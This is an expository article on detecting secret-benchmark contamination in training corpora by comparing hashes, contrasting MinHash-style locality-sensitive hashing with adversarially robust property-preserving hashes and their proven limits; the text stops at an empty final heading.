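# Checking a training corpus for a secret benchmark with adversarially robust hashing

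## A secret benchmark, a secret training corpus and a test for copies

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with reference answers. A language model's score on a benchmark is evidence of ability only if the model was not trained on the items. Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark items or texts that reveal them. A contaminated model can reproduce answers from its training data, so its score alone does not distinguish recall from skill.

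Developers build training corpora from much of the public web, so a good deal of contamination is accidental. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files. They also collect blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups of its items. Fine-tuning sets may contain questions and answers in the benchmark's style. Some developers add the items deliberately to raise a leaderboard score. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes another route, in which researchers who send test questions to a commercial model disclose them to its owner. A survey it cites estimated that 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks had reached closed models in this way.

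The problem persists despite better practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a recent base model (a model before fine-tuning) can write out 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval, including solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks it had published in August 2024, citing flawed tests and leakage into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Coding scores matter commercially because AI companies use them to promote new models and customers use them to choose tools, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

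### Why both sides keep their data secret

Benchmark owners have responded by keeping test material secret. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) argues that a model's maker could overfit any finite test unless the test is kept secret from them. Many benchmarks now publish one set of items for quick experiments and hold back another, a practice that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls common. When the analysis firm Artificial Analysis revised its composite index of model performance in October 2026, tests with private items or held-out answers made up 60% of it, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026). Some owners also want secrecy because a test of dangerous knowledge, in cybersecurity for instance, may contain material that nobody should publish.

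The owner of a secret benchmark still wants someone to search the training corpus, because the benchmark can end up there anyway. Its writers may have adapted items from textbooks or forums that crawlers also visited, and an insider may leak it. Evaluation can also expose the questions, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see every one. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives this as the reason the organisers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept the fully held-out set back.

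A developer can, in principle, easily search its training corpus for a public benchmark because it can download the items. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI and Meta did this for GPT-4 and Llama 2 and reported how scores differed between contaminated and clean items. When the benchmark is secret, no single party holds both the corpus and the items. The benchmark's owner cannot hand over the items without causing the leak it wants to prevent.

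The developer has its own reasons to refuse to share its corpus. Bucknall and colleagues note that corpora are expensive to assemble and that exclusive sources give a developer an edge over rivals. They add that a corpus may contain user data from the developer's other services, which privacy law may forbid it to pass on, and that secrecy is a defence against copyright claims. According to Reuel and colleagues, sharing it could also reveal that a developer knowingly trained on illegally collected data.

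Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of deadlock a mutual privacy problem. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. The problem is mutual when neither P_M ∩ R_E nor P_E ∩ R_M is empty. In a search for copies, the corpus is in the first intersection, and the benchmark items are in the second if the owner must do the searching.

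Current disclosure law offers little help. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify the minimum disclosure needed for each aim of data transparency. An outsider checking for test items needs what they call membership access, a yes-or-no answer on whether a given document is in the dataset. They find no current policy that mandates it. Even if one did, a plain membership query would not suit a secret benchmark, because the person asking has to reveal the document.

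### Comparing digests instead of texts

A neutral intermediary that sees both the benchmark and the corpus could check one against the other, but both sides would have to trust it, and developers would have to give up some control. Sealed computing environments can do part of the intermediary's job, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot of this. In the approach examined here, the parties instead exchange and compare short fingerprints of their texts.

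A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output, the digest. *Hashmarks* (2023) uses password systems to explain how one can check an answer without storing it. The server hashes the password at registration and keeps only the digest. At each login, it hashes what the user typed and compares the two digests. Cryptographers design such functions so that nobody can feasibly compute an input from its digest, but anyone who has the digest can still find a guessable input by hashing guesses until one matches.

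An ordinary cryptographic hash can show only whether two inputs are identical, because changing even a comma produces a completely different digest. This makes it a poor tool for finding copies, which often contain small edits. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that exact matching often overlooks contaminated items. Finding edited copies requires digests that still show whether two inputs were close. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) introduced a general notion of this kind. A property-preserving hash (PPH) consists of a compressing function h and an evaluation procedure that takes h(x) and h(y) and decides whether x and y have some property in common, without access to x or y.

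Two arrangements for a contamination check follow from examples in their paper. In one example, police authority A has a photograph of a suspect and compares its digest with the digests of all the photographs in authority B's database. In a contamination check, the evaluator, who owns the benchmark, takes A's role, and the developer takes B's. The developer hashes each piece of its corpus and sends the digests to the evaluator, who hashes the benchmark items on its own machines and runs the comparisons. The developer receives no information about the items. But the evaluator now has a digest of every piece of the corpus and can compare them with any text it likes, including text outside the benchmark.

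The other arrangement adds a third party. Boyle and colleagues relate their hashes to a model from communication theory in which Alice and Bob each hold one input, share a random string that fixes the hash function, and each send one message to Charlie, who must determine whether the property holds. In this arrangement, Alice is the developer, Bob is the benchmark owner, and Charlie is an independent evaluator who receives digests from both. The benchmark items stay hidden from both the developer and the evaluator. This suits an owner who trusts an outside body to report the result honestly but does not want it to hold the questions.

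In the third-party arrangement, both sides must know the hash function to use it. When the owner evaluates, the developer must still know it. Either way, a party with something to gain can study the function before choosing its inputs.

### Distance, threshold and the two errors

"Close" needs a definition. The Hamming distance between two bit strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. A threshold query asks whether two strings lie within distance t of each other, for a t fixed in advance. (Some papers ask for a distance strictly below t, which only shifts the threshold by one.)

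Text must be turned into bits before any of this applies. *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, by Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, describes a common approach, which is to list possible features and record a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each it lacks.

Suppose a benchmark item is represented by the eight-bit string 10110010 and t = 2. A deliberately naive hash keeps only bits 1, 4 and 7, so the item's digest is 111. The evaluation procedure outputs "close" when two digests are equal. The results for four strings from a corpus are as follows.

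| String in the corpus | Distance from the item | Digest | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10010011 | 2 | 111 | close | correct |
| 01110100 | 4 | 010 | far | correct |
| 00110010 | 1 | 011 | far | missed copy |
| 11011111 | 5 | 111 | close | false alarm |

The hash misses a copy when it answers "far" for a close pair, and raises a false alarm when it answers "close" for a distant pair. Of the 256 possible eight-bit strings, it misses a copy on 21 and raises a false alarm on 16, so it is right about 86% of the time on a string picked at random. It is useless against an opponent who knows which three bits it keeps. Such an opponent can hide a copy every time by flipping bit 1, and can cause a false alarm by scrambling the five bits it drops, since that leaves the digest unchanged.

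That gap between random and chosen inputs is the reason for robust hashing. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) explains that the usual guarantees for compressing algorithms assume inputs that are independent of the algorithm's random choices. A PPH is robust if it is correct, except with negligible probability, even on inputs that a computationally bounded adversary picks after seeing the hash function. Pairs that produce a wrong answer may well exist, but finding them must be computationally infeasible.

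### What a certificate of absence would need

A certificate that a corpus contains no near-copies of a benchmark's items covers every pair of item and document, so a single missed copy makes it false. The certificate depends on four conditions, all of which must hold.

1. The comparison is correct on chosen inputs. This is what robustness means, and it separates robust hashes from locality-sensitive hashes (LSH), the standard tool for finding near-duplicates, whose outputs collide often for close inputs and seldom for distant ones. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (2021) draws the contrast in these terms: a robust hash keeps its guarantee when someone picks both inputs after seeing the function, and an LSH does not.

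2. Neither side's data leaks. Robustness is a promise about right answers and carries no promise of secrecy. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025), which builds a hash for a different measure of distance, still lists a provably hiding scheme among the goals for future work.

3. The hashed data is the data used in training. A developer could hash a clean corpus and train on another one, and every comparison would come out correct. Shen and colleagues meet the same obstacle with membership queries, where checking that the answers are true requires access to the training data itself.

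4. Closeness in the chosen distance tracks contamination. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime. The benchmark version differs from the training version only by an opening sentence that tells the model it is a helpful code assistant. A reader sees the same question, but a position-by-position comparison of the raw text would find almost nothing aligned. Translations are harder still. Rajore and colleagues count them as contamination, because a model may carry an answer over from one language to another, and no count of edits would place the two texts near each other.

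By definition, a robust hash addresses only the first of these. The others depend on what else the parties use with it and how they turn text into bits.

### Who gains from each error

A cheating developer has trained on benchmark items, by design or after discovering a leak, and needs the comparison to output "far" so that the copies are missed. Because it already has the items, it can try small rewordings until it finds one that still teaches the model the answer but whose digest makes the comparison output "far", and then put that version in the corpus. An honest developer that has never seen the items has neither the means nor the motive to do this, so the relevant error rate for honest developers is the ordinary one, on inputs that nobody chose to cause an error.

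A hostile benchmark owner, who can be a competitor, may want false alarms. Rajore and colleagues observe that AI companies keep internal benchmarks as a commercial advantage, and they propose letting rivals' models be tested on these benchmarks. A false match would discredit a clean model and might give the owner a pretext for demanding to see the "matching" documents. To produce one, the owner needs a text that appears close to some document in the corpus but is far from it. The owner can easily guess a document in the corpus, because any large web corpus is likely to include the best-known pages.

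Deliberate false alarms are a practical concern. Apple proposed a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse on users' devices, using a hash called NeuralHash that was meant to recognise similar pictures. People soon found completely different images whose hashes matched, and Holmgren and colleagues list the resulting privacy violations among the reasons Apple shelved the system. Boyle and colleagues describe the same problem with faces. Earlier techniques caught a person who slightly changed her appearance to evade detection, but offered no guarantee against someone who changed it to pass for somebody else. A hash that is robust in only one direction, such as the ℓ1-distance hash, would protect only one party to a contamination check.

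The value of the protection against false alarms depends on who runs the comparison. An owner that evaluates its own benchmark can falsely announce a match without defeating any hash, unless someone else can repeat the computation. With a third-party evaluator, the owner must submit a misleading digest. But it can copy a paragraph from a popular website into the benchmark, which is easier than defeating the hash. The evaluator will then find a genuine match, and only an audit of the benchmark itself would expose the trick.

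## How locality-sensitive hashing finds near-duplicates and how chosen inputs defeat it

Developers already search their training corpora for near-copies so that they can delete duplicate documents before training. *SEDD* (2025) describes LSH combined with a technique called MinHash as the de facto standard for this. An evaluator could use the same software to look for copies of benchmark items, but it would bring the same error rates.

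### Functions that collide more often for close inputs

An LSH scheme picks its hash function at random from a family of functions. O’Donnell, Wu and Zhou, in *Optimal lower bounds for locality sensitive hashing (except when q is tiny)*, restate the definition that Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani introduced in 1998. For a distance r, a factor c > 1 and probabilities p1 > p2, a family is (r, cr, p1, p2)-sensitive if

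- two inputs at distance r or less receive the same digest with probability at least p1, and
- two inputs at distance cr or more receive the same digest with probability at most p2.

The definition leaves open what happens between r and cr, so an LSH answers only the gap version of a threshold query.

For Hamming distance on strings of d bits, the simplest family is bit sampling, which picks one position at random and returns the bit there. Two strings that differ in r positions agree at a random position with probability 1 − r/d, so p1 = 1 − r/d and p2 = 1 − cr/d. With d = 1,000, r = 50 and c = 2, these are 0.95 and 0.90, so a single bit hardly separates close pairs from distant ones.

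Reading k random positions instead of one changes the collision probabilities from p1 and p2 to p1^k and p2^k. The naive three-bit hash of the previous section was a fixed example with k = 3. At k = 132, a pair at distance 50 collides about once in 870 draws and a pair at distance 100 about once in 1.1 million. The closer pair is over 1,000 times more likely to collide, but the hash still misses nearly every close pair. The remedy is to draw many such functions independently, build a table for each, and treat two strings as a candidate pair if they collide in at least one table.

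The standard number of tables is λ·n^ρ, where n is the number of stored strings, λ controls the failure rate and ρ = log(1/p1)/log(1/p2). In the example, ρ is about 0.487, so a million strings with λ = 4 require roughly 3,300 tables. A pair at distance 50 then collides in at least one table about 98% of the time.

Lookup is fast because each table sorts the strings into buckets by digest, and the search checks only one bucket per table for each query. In the example, even if all million strings lay at distance 100 from the query, only about 3,000 of them would share a bucket with it by chance. Leskovec (2025), in lecture slides on mining large datasets, contrasts this with comparing all pairs, where the work grows with the square of the collection's size. The slides also note that the search misses some similar items because they never share a bucket.

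### MinHash and bands

The usual measure of similarity between texts is the Jaccard similarity of their shingle sets. If A and B are the shingle sets of two texts, their similarity is s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* uses shingling to turn the search for plagiarised or mirrored web pages into a search for overlapping sets.

MinHash is an LSH for this measure. A hash function assigns a random-looking number to every possible shingle, and the digest of a text is the lowest number assigned to any of its shingles. Among all the shingles that occur in either text, each is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the digests agree exactly when the shingle with the lowest number occurs in both texts. So the two digests agree with probability s.

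Many such functions together give a signature, a list of lowest numbers. The software cuts the signature into B bands of R values and puts each band into a bucket. Two texts become a candidate pair if all R values agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability s^R, and all B bands fail with probability (1 − s^R)^B, so the chance of catching the pair is

1 − (1 − s^R)^B.

With 20 bands of 5, a pair with s = 0.8 agrees on any given band with probability 0.8^5 ≈ 0.328. It disagrees on all 20 with probability 0.672^20 ≈ 0.00036, so the search catches it about 99.96% of the time. At s = 0.5, the pair agrees on a given band with probability 0.031, and the search catches it about 47% of the time. At s = 0.2, the search catches it about 0.6% of the time.

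Pipelines for training data use quite different settings. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus built with 14 bands of 8 on shingles of five characters. *Zyda* (2024) describes an open corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens built with shingles of 13 words, using 9 bands of 13 for a similarity threshold of 80% and 32 bands of 4 for 40%. With these settings, the formula gives the following chances of catching a near-duplicate.

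| Setting | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 | 47% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 14 bands of 8 (*Mix, MinHash, and Match*) | 5% | 92% | 99.96% |
| 9 bands of 13 (*Zyda*, 80% threshold) | 0.1% | 40% | 93% |
| 32 bands of 4 (*Zyda*, 40% threshold) | 87% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The setting for an 80% threshold misses most pairs that are exactly 80% similar. That is tolerable in deduplication, where a leftover duplicate wastes a little computing time, but the setting would be a poor basis for certifying that a corpus contains no copies. The looser setting catches far more pairs, and *Zyda* reports that it also found duplicates with the same content in different formats.

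Looser settings also let through less similar pairs, so these pipelines check each candidate again. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* compares the full signatures and keeps pairs whose estimated similarity is at least 0.8. An earlier pipeline, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), also required an edit similarity above 0.8, which requires both texts to compute. An evaluator who has only digests can compare signatures but cannot compute edit similarity. The signature estimate is also rough, with a standard error of about 0.04 for 112 values and a true similarity of 0.8.

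### Defeating MinHash when the functions are known

All these percentages are calculated for two fixed texts and randomly chosen functions, so they don't apply when an adversary sees the functions before writing the text.

Suppose a leaked benchmark item has 200 features (shingles, which we assume for now can be swapped freely), and the evaluator uses 20 bands of 5 hash functions each. The developer knows all 100 functions. For each band, the developer finds the feature with the lowest number under the band's first function and replaces it with a new one. This changes the lowest number under that function, so the band no longer matches the original item's. After at most 20 replacements, none of the bands match.

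The altered set still shares 180 features with the original, out of 220 in the two sets together, so the similarity is 180/220 ≈ 0.82. By the formula, the chance of a miss at that similarity is about 1 in 9,300 for texts chosen without regard to the hash functions, but here the miss is certain. The developer often needs fewer than 20 replacements, because replacing a feature that supplies a value to two bands breaks both.

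The attack would also work if the evaluator compared whole signatures. With 100 hash functions and 200 features, some features supply two or three of the signature's values. A developer who replaces the 20 features that supply the most changes about 40 of the 100 values. The evaluator would then estimate a similarity near 0.6 and discard the pair.

The example is weaker for real text, where the developer has less freedom. Changing one word changes every shingle that contains it. With five-word shingles, 20 well-separated word changes replace 100 of the 200 shingles with 100 new ones, and the similarity falls to 100/300 ≈ 0.33. By the formula, a pair that far apart already has only an 8% chance of being caught, so the developer would have gained little from knowing the functions.

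Still, the disturbance also helps the developer, because a run of five neighbouring shingles supplies a value to 2.4 of the 20 bands on average, and changing a well-chosen word breaks more bands. If eight changes were enough, the similarity would be 160/240 ≈ 0.67, a level at which unplanned edits would escape detection only about 6% of the time. Each changed sentence must also still teach the model the answer. The set-level attack shows that the guarantee no longer holds, but how easily a developer could exploit this in fluent prose would have to be tested.

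False alarms are easier to produce. To share one band with a known web page, a hostile benchmark owner copies the five features that supply that band's values and fills the rest of the item with features that hash to higher values. Two sets of 200 features can thus form a candidate pair with only five in common. If the owner copies every feature that supplies any of the 100 values, about 79 on average, and fills the rest the same way, the two signatures are identical, so comparing them cannot distinguish the texts even though their true similarity is only about 0.25.

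### An attack that uses only the answers

Keeping an LSH's functions secret would not protect it in the arrangements described in the previous section, because the developer hashes its own corpus and so must know the functions. Secrecy would require a trusted service that did all the hashing and returned only the answers. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024) prove in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* that those answers can be enough to find a missed copy.

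Their attacker knows the stored strings and the parameters of a bit-sampling LSH, but not which positions it reads. A query returns a stored string that is within distance cr and shares a bucket with it, or nothing if no such string exists. The attacker wins by finding a query that lies within r of a stored string but returns nothing. The proof needs a target z, a stored string at least 2cr from every other, so that any query near z returns either z or nothing.

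1. Choose a random query q somewhat closer to z than r. It probably shares a bucket with z in only a few tables.
2. Flip further random bits, moving away from z, until the distance is cr. At that distance the query almost certainly returns nothing.
3. Search by halving along the path between the two strings for the single bit at which the answer changes from z to nothing. Every table that still matched just before that point must read this bit.
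4. Flip that one bit in the original q. At least one matching table drops out, while q has moved only one step. Repeat until none is left.

The attack produces a string within r of z that the data structure fails to match. If the LSH fails on a fixed query with probability δ, the attack takes O(log(cr)·log(1/δ)) queries, while random guessing takes on the order of 1/δ. Adding tables to make δ tiny is therefore a weak defence, because the number of queries the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

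The theorem's constants keep it far from practical use. One of its conditions, λ ≤ n^(1/8)/(8e²) − 1, can hold only if the collection has more than 100 trillion strings, so the evidence for realistic sizes is experimental. Kapralov and colleagues ran the attack on three synthetic datasets and three real ones (handwritten digits, records of website visits and descriptions of mushrooms), with up to 10,000 points each and r set at 15% of the string length. On most of them, the attack reliably produced an empty answer only at distances well beyond r, where an empty answer is no longer an error. They attribute the weaker results on real data to sparser points and the lack of a truly isolated one. A newly written benchmark question might be isolated in the required sense, unlike one that has been copied many times.

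Search systems of this kind can use versions of LSH that never miss a close string, though an adversary may then be able to make them slow. Other defences store up to d times as much data or add noise to hide the random choices, and both did well against this attack in the experiments, even with limited space. *Efficient Algorithms For Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* also relies on hiding the randomness from the adversary, but a developer that must compute digests itself already has the randomness.

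### Why the error cannot become negligible

Even without an adversary, an LSH that only tests digests for equality unavoidably makes some errors. *Lower bounds on Locality Sensitive Hashing*, by Motwani, Naor and Panigrahy, gave the first lower bound on ρ, about 0.46/c for Hamming distance. O'Donnell and colleagues raised it to 1/c, minus a term that approaches zero as the strings get longer, and bit sampling achieves that value. The same bound holds for Jaccard distance, so it also applies to MinHash.

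Ignoring the vanishing term, ρ ≥ 1/c is equivalent to p2 ≥ p1^c. With c = 2, a hash that gives the same digest to 99% of close pairs must also do so for at least 98% of pairs twice as far apart. If it matches those distant pairs only once in a million, it can match close pairs at most once in a thousand. Reading more positions does not improve this tradeoff, because it raises p1 and p2 to the same power and leaves ρ unchanged.

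The proof compares a random string with a noisy copy, made by rerandomising each bit with a small probability of about u. The distance between the two is close to ud/2, and K(u) is the probability that they get the same digest. By Fourier analysis, K(u) is a sum of decaying exponentials with non-negative weights, so its logarithm is a convex function of u. The logarithm starts at zero because identical strings always collide. Convexity then implies that it falls at least 1/c as far between 0 and u as it does between 0 and cu. The collision probability therefore cannot stay near 1 up to distance r and then drop sharply before distance cr.

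The theorem holds for a suitably chosen r that is small compared with d, and it assumes that p2 is not exponentially small in d. Without the assumption about p2, a useless family would violate the bound. This family has one function for each close pair, under which only those two strings collide, and one of these functions is picked at random. Distant pairs never collide, so ρ is 0, but a given close pair almost never collides either.

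Holmgren and colleagues conclude that a locality-sensitive hash (LSH), viewed as a property-preserving hash (PPH) whose evaluation procedure only checks whether two digests are equal, cannot reach negligible error even on inputs fixed in advance, and so cannot be robust. Accepting a match in any one of many tables can lower the error, but the number of tables grows quickly. With ρ = 1/2, keeping misses rare and the false-alarm rate at ε takes on the order of 1/ε tables, or about a billion tables for one false alarm in a billion. This limit comes from the equality test rather than from hashing itself. Holmgren and colleagues also note that, for the gap version, a richer evaluation procedure achieves negligible error with short digests, provided that nobody uses knowledge of the hash function to choose the inputs.

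### Accidental contamination

Most leaks involve no opponent, so the banding formula applies to them unchanged. With 20 bands of 5, it gives a miss rate of 1 in 2,800 at similarity 0.8. That rate is far from negligible in the cryptographic sense, but it may be good enough for an honest audit.

Whether the search is good enough depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Suppose that a corpus contains one copy of each of 1,000 benchmark items, all at similarity 0.8, and that misses are independent. The search finds nearly all of them, with about a 30% chance of missing at least one. If the copies are at similarity 0.5 instead, it misses around 530. But a single hit is enough to show that the benchmark has leaked, and the chance of missing all of ten copies at similarity 0.5 is about 0.2%. LSH is therefore much better at detecting an accidental leak than at certifying that a corpus contains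 no copies.

Accidental false alarms are manageable too. If an item had a similarity of 0.05 with each of a billion unrelated documents, it would share a band with about 6,000 of them, and comparing full signatures would remove practically all of these.

When duplication is accidental, the larger risk is comparing the wrong units of text. A question of 50 shingles, copied word for word into a web page of 5,000, has a Jaccard similarity of 0.01 with that page, and 20 bands of 5 would flag the pair with a probability of about two in a billion. Software that deduplicates whole documents would miss the copy, so the evaluator has to cut the corpus into pieces about as long as the items. Cutting the corpus does not help find semantic duplicates, which may share hardly any shingles with the original.

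If the evaluator draws the hash functions only after the corpus is fixed, a dishonest developer cannot tailor its rewordings to them. It is then in nearly the same position as an honest developer, and the ordinary error rates apply. But the evaluator needs new functions for each audit, because a developer that has seen the old ones can prepare its next corpus against them. The evaluator also needs some assurance that the corpus was fixed before the functions were drawn.

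## What a robust property-preserving hash promises, and the proven limits

Drawing new hash functions for every audit protects an LSH only if nobody sees them before the corpus is final. A robust PPH has to stay correct even if the developer has studied the function for years.

### The definition

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) follows Boyle and colleagues in defining a property-preserving hash (PPH) for a property P of two n-bit strings as three efficient algorithms.

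- Sample picks a hash function h at random from a family.
- Hash takes h and an n-bit string x and outputs a digest h(x) of m bits, where m is smaller than n.
- Eval takes h and two digests and outputs one bit.

In a search for near-copies, P is the threshold query, which returns 1 for "close" and 0 for "far". A basic PPH must handle any two inputs x and y fixed before h is chosen. The probability over the choice of h that Eval(h, h(x), h(y)) differs from P(x, y) must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in λ as λ, which sets the strength of the cryptography, grows.

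A game defines the robust version.

1. Sample picks h.
2. An adversary that runs in polynomial time receives the full description of h.
3. The adversary outputs x and y.
4. It wins if Eval(h, h(x), h(y)) differs from P(x, y).

The hash is robust if every such adversary has a negligible chance of winning. In the gap version, pairs whose distance falls inside the gap do not count as wins.

The guarantee extends to a whole audit because one bad pair is enough to win the game. If a developer and a benchmark owner could together produce a corpus and a benchmark with a single wrong comparison, anyone holding both sets of texts could find that pair by checking every answer against the true distance, and win. With an LSH, by contrast, the expected number of errors grows with the number of comparisons.

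The game assumes that both digests are outputs of Hash, so it does not cover a developer who submits an arbitrary string in place of a digest.

The definition also doesn't require a digest to hide its input. If you take a robust PPH with digests well below n bits and append the first 100 bits of x to each digest, the result is still a robust PPH, because Eval can ignore the extra bits. Boyle and colleagues contrast their hashes with secure sketches, one of the earlier face-matching techniques mentioned in the first section. A secure sketch hides information about its input from anyone who does not already have something close to it. For Hamming distance, correctness itself makes a digest reveal information about its input. Lin and colleagues prove that with any such PPH, someone who has h(x) and a string close to x can compute exactly where the two differ.

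### Universal and collision-resistant hashing

Holmgren and colleagues use the simplest property, equality, to explain the step from basic to robust hashing. Let A be a random matrix of zeros and ones with λ rows and n columns, and let the digest of x be Ax, computed modulo 2. Two different strings chosen before A is drawn share a digest with probability 2^−λ, so this universal hash is a basic PPH for equality. But anyone who knows A can find a nonzero z with Az = 0, and then x and x ⊕ z (x with its bits flipped wherever z has a 1) share a digest for every x.

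A collision-resistant hash also has colliding inputs, since there are more inputs than digests, but nobody can feasibly find them. This makes it a robust PPH for equality. Boyle and colleagues set out to build robust PPHs for other properties.

### Why a separate Eval procedure helps

As the previous section showed, an LSH that almost never misses a close pair must also match most pairs twice as far apart. This is because it tests digests for equality, which is transitive, while closeness is not. If y lies halfway between x and z and shares a digest with each of them, then x and z share that digest too. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* notes that perceptual hashes for images have the same problem, because they must also give similar pictures identical digests.

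A separate Eval procedure removes the constraint. For instance, an Eval that counts the positions where two digests differ can output "close" for x and y and for y and z, but "far" for x and z. The lower bounds on LSH concern collision probabilities, so they do not apply to Eval.

### How much the adversary may see

Boyle and colleagues define four levels of protection, which differ in the adversary's access to the hash function. Each would suit a different kind of audit.

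| Level | What the adversary can use | Audit in which this level is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | nothing | all texts are final before anyone draws the function |
| Evaluation oracle | Eval's answers on inputs of its choice | a trusted service does all the hashing and returns only verdicts |
| Double oracle | digests and answers, but not the function | a trusted service hashes texts on request and returns digests |
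| Direct access | the full description of h | each party hashes its own texts |

For the exact threshold query, any hash that meets the first level also meets the second. Eval's answers are correct except with negligible probability, so an adversary could compute them from the true distances and learns nothing about h from them. But in the gap version, answers for distances inside the gap may depend on h, and an adversary can then learn something about it. The attack on bit sampling in the previous section used queries in this range.

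Encryption is enough to get from the second level to the third. The hash function encrypts each digest under a secret key, and Eval decrypts both digests before comparing them. This requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. According to Holmgren and colleagues, it adds O(λ) bits to each digest.

Neither intermediate level suits an audit in which the developer hashes its own corpus, because the developer must then know the function, including any key, as it would with an LSH. If the evaluator kept the key, the developer would have to hand over its documents or run an interactive protocol that hashes them without revealing them. Either option would lose the main advantage of the approach, which is that the developer sends a single message containing the digests. An owner that evaluates its own benchmark would also hold the key and could use it to search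 for false alarms. Holmgren and colleagues mention a heuristic workaround, which is to publish Hash and Eval as obfuscated programs that contain the key but conceal it. Without such a workaround, the audit requires direct-access robustness, which is what "robust" means from here on.

### How short a digest can be

Holmgren and colleagues prove that a PPH for the exact threshold query needs digests of at least log₂ C(n, t) bits, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t positions out of n. The bound applies to both robust and non-robust hashes if the error on a fixed pair is below 1/(2n).

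The proof bounds the chance of guessing a random n-bit string x from its digest h(x). A guess made without the digest succeeds with probability 2^−n, and an m-bit digest can raise this by a factor of at most 2^m. One way to guess x from h(x) is to pick a random string y, which lies at distance exactly t from x with probability C(n, t)/2^n. When it does, h(x) and y together are enough to recover x more than half the time. So 2^m must be at least about C(n, t).

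For strings of 1,000 bits, the minimum hash length is about 78 bits at t = 10, 282 bits at t = 50 and 464 bits at t = 100. At t = 500 it is almost 1,000 bits, so the hash is barely shorter than the string. An earlier bound by Fleischhacker and colleagues gave the minimum only up to a constant factor.

### Properties that rule out compression

For some properties, which Boyle and colleagues call reconstructing, a PPH cannot shorten its input by even one bit. A property is reconstructing if someone who may ask for P(x, y) for any y can efficiently work out x from the answers. A compressing hash gives some different strings x₁ and x₂ the same digest, so Eval gives the same answers for both. The true answers must differ for some y, since otherwise no series of questions could tell x₁ from x₂. Eval is therefore wrong for one of them at that y. The full proof shows that guessing finds such an error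 with non-negligible probability.

The predicate "Is x greater than y?" is reconstructing because a binary search finds x in n questions. The threshold query at t = n/2 is also reconstructing. A random string that agrees with x in a given position is slightly more likely to lie within n/2 of x than one that disagrees, so enough random questions reveal every bit. This strategy fails when t is small because a random string almost never lies within t of x.

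Boyle and colleagues also list set disjointness and inner product among the properties that allow no compression. Disjointness matters for text because an obvious contamination test checks whether a document and a benchmark item share any shingle. Checking whether the document's shingle set overlaps with the one-element set {i}, for every possible shingle i, reveals the whole set. A digest that reliably supports these checks therefore needs about as many bits as a compact list of the document's shingles. The same one-element sets also reveal the document's set if the property is the inner product modulo 2, which is the parity of the number of shared elements.

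Allowing a gap between near and far distances does not always make compression possible. Boyle and colleagues prove that no compressing hash exists for Hamming distance with a threshold of n/2 and a margin of √n/2 on either side. At n = 10,000, Eval would have to separate distances up to 4,950 from distances of 5,050 or more. The distance between two random strings of this length averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the margin is no wider than ordinary chance variation. Each bit of x slightly shifts the distance from x to random public strings, and a hash precise enough to detect that shift would let its user recover any bit of x. This result does not rule out a hash for finding near-copies, where the threshold would be far below n/2.

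### Why robustness depends on hard problems

Short digests make errors unavoidable, so a robust hash can only make them hard to find. Boyle and colleagues show this with a packing argument. For n = 1,000 and t = 50, coding theory guarantees a set of more than 2^713 strings that all lie more than 50 apart. If digests have 713 bits or fewer, two of these strings, x and y, must share one. Eval then receives the same digests for (x, y) as for (x, x). It has to output "close" for (x, x), so it raises a false alarm on (x, y). An adversary with unlimited computing power could find the pair by exhaustive search.

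A robust PPH for the exact threshold query is also collision-resistant. If two different strings x and y share a digest, there is some z within t of one but not the other. Eval receives the same digests for (x, z) and (y, z), so its answer is wrong for one of the pairs. Boyle and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of properties, direct-access robustness implies collision-resistant hash functions, and even double-oracle robustness implies one-way functions. A certificate based on such a hash could no longer be trusted if somebody broke the underlying assumption before the parties chose their texts.

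Holmgren and colleagues found one way to avoid assumptions, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Their Hash algorithm uses fresh random bits each time, and the guarantee holds only if the adversary chooses both inputs before seeing any of those bits. The digest length includes a term of order √(λn log n). This scheme would not work for an audit, because a dishonest developer would run Hash and could try different random bits, or revise a document after seeing its digest.

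### The gap version and linear sketches

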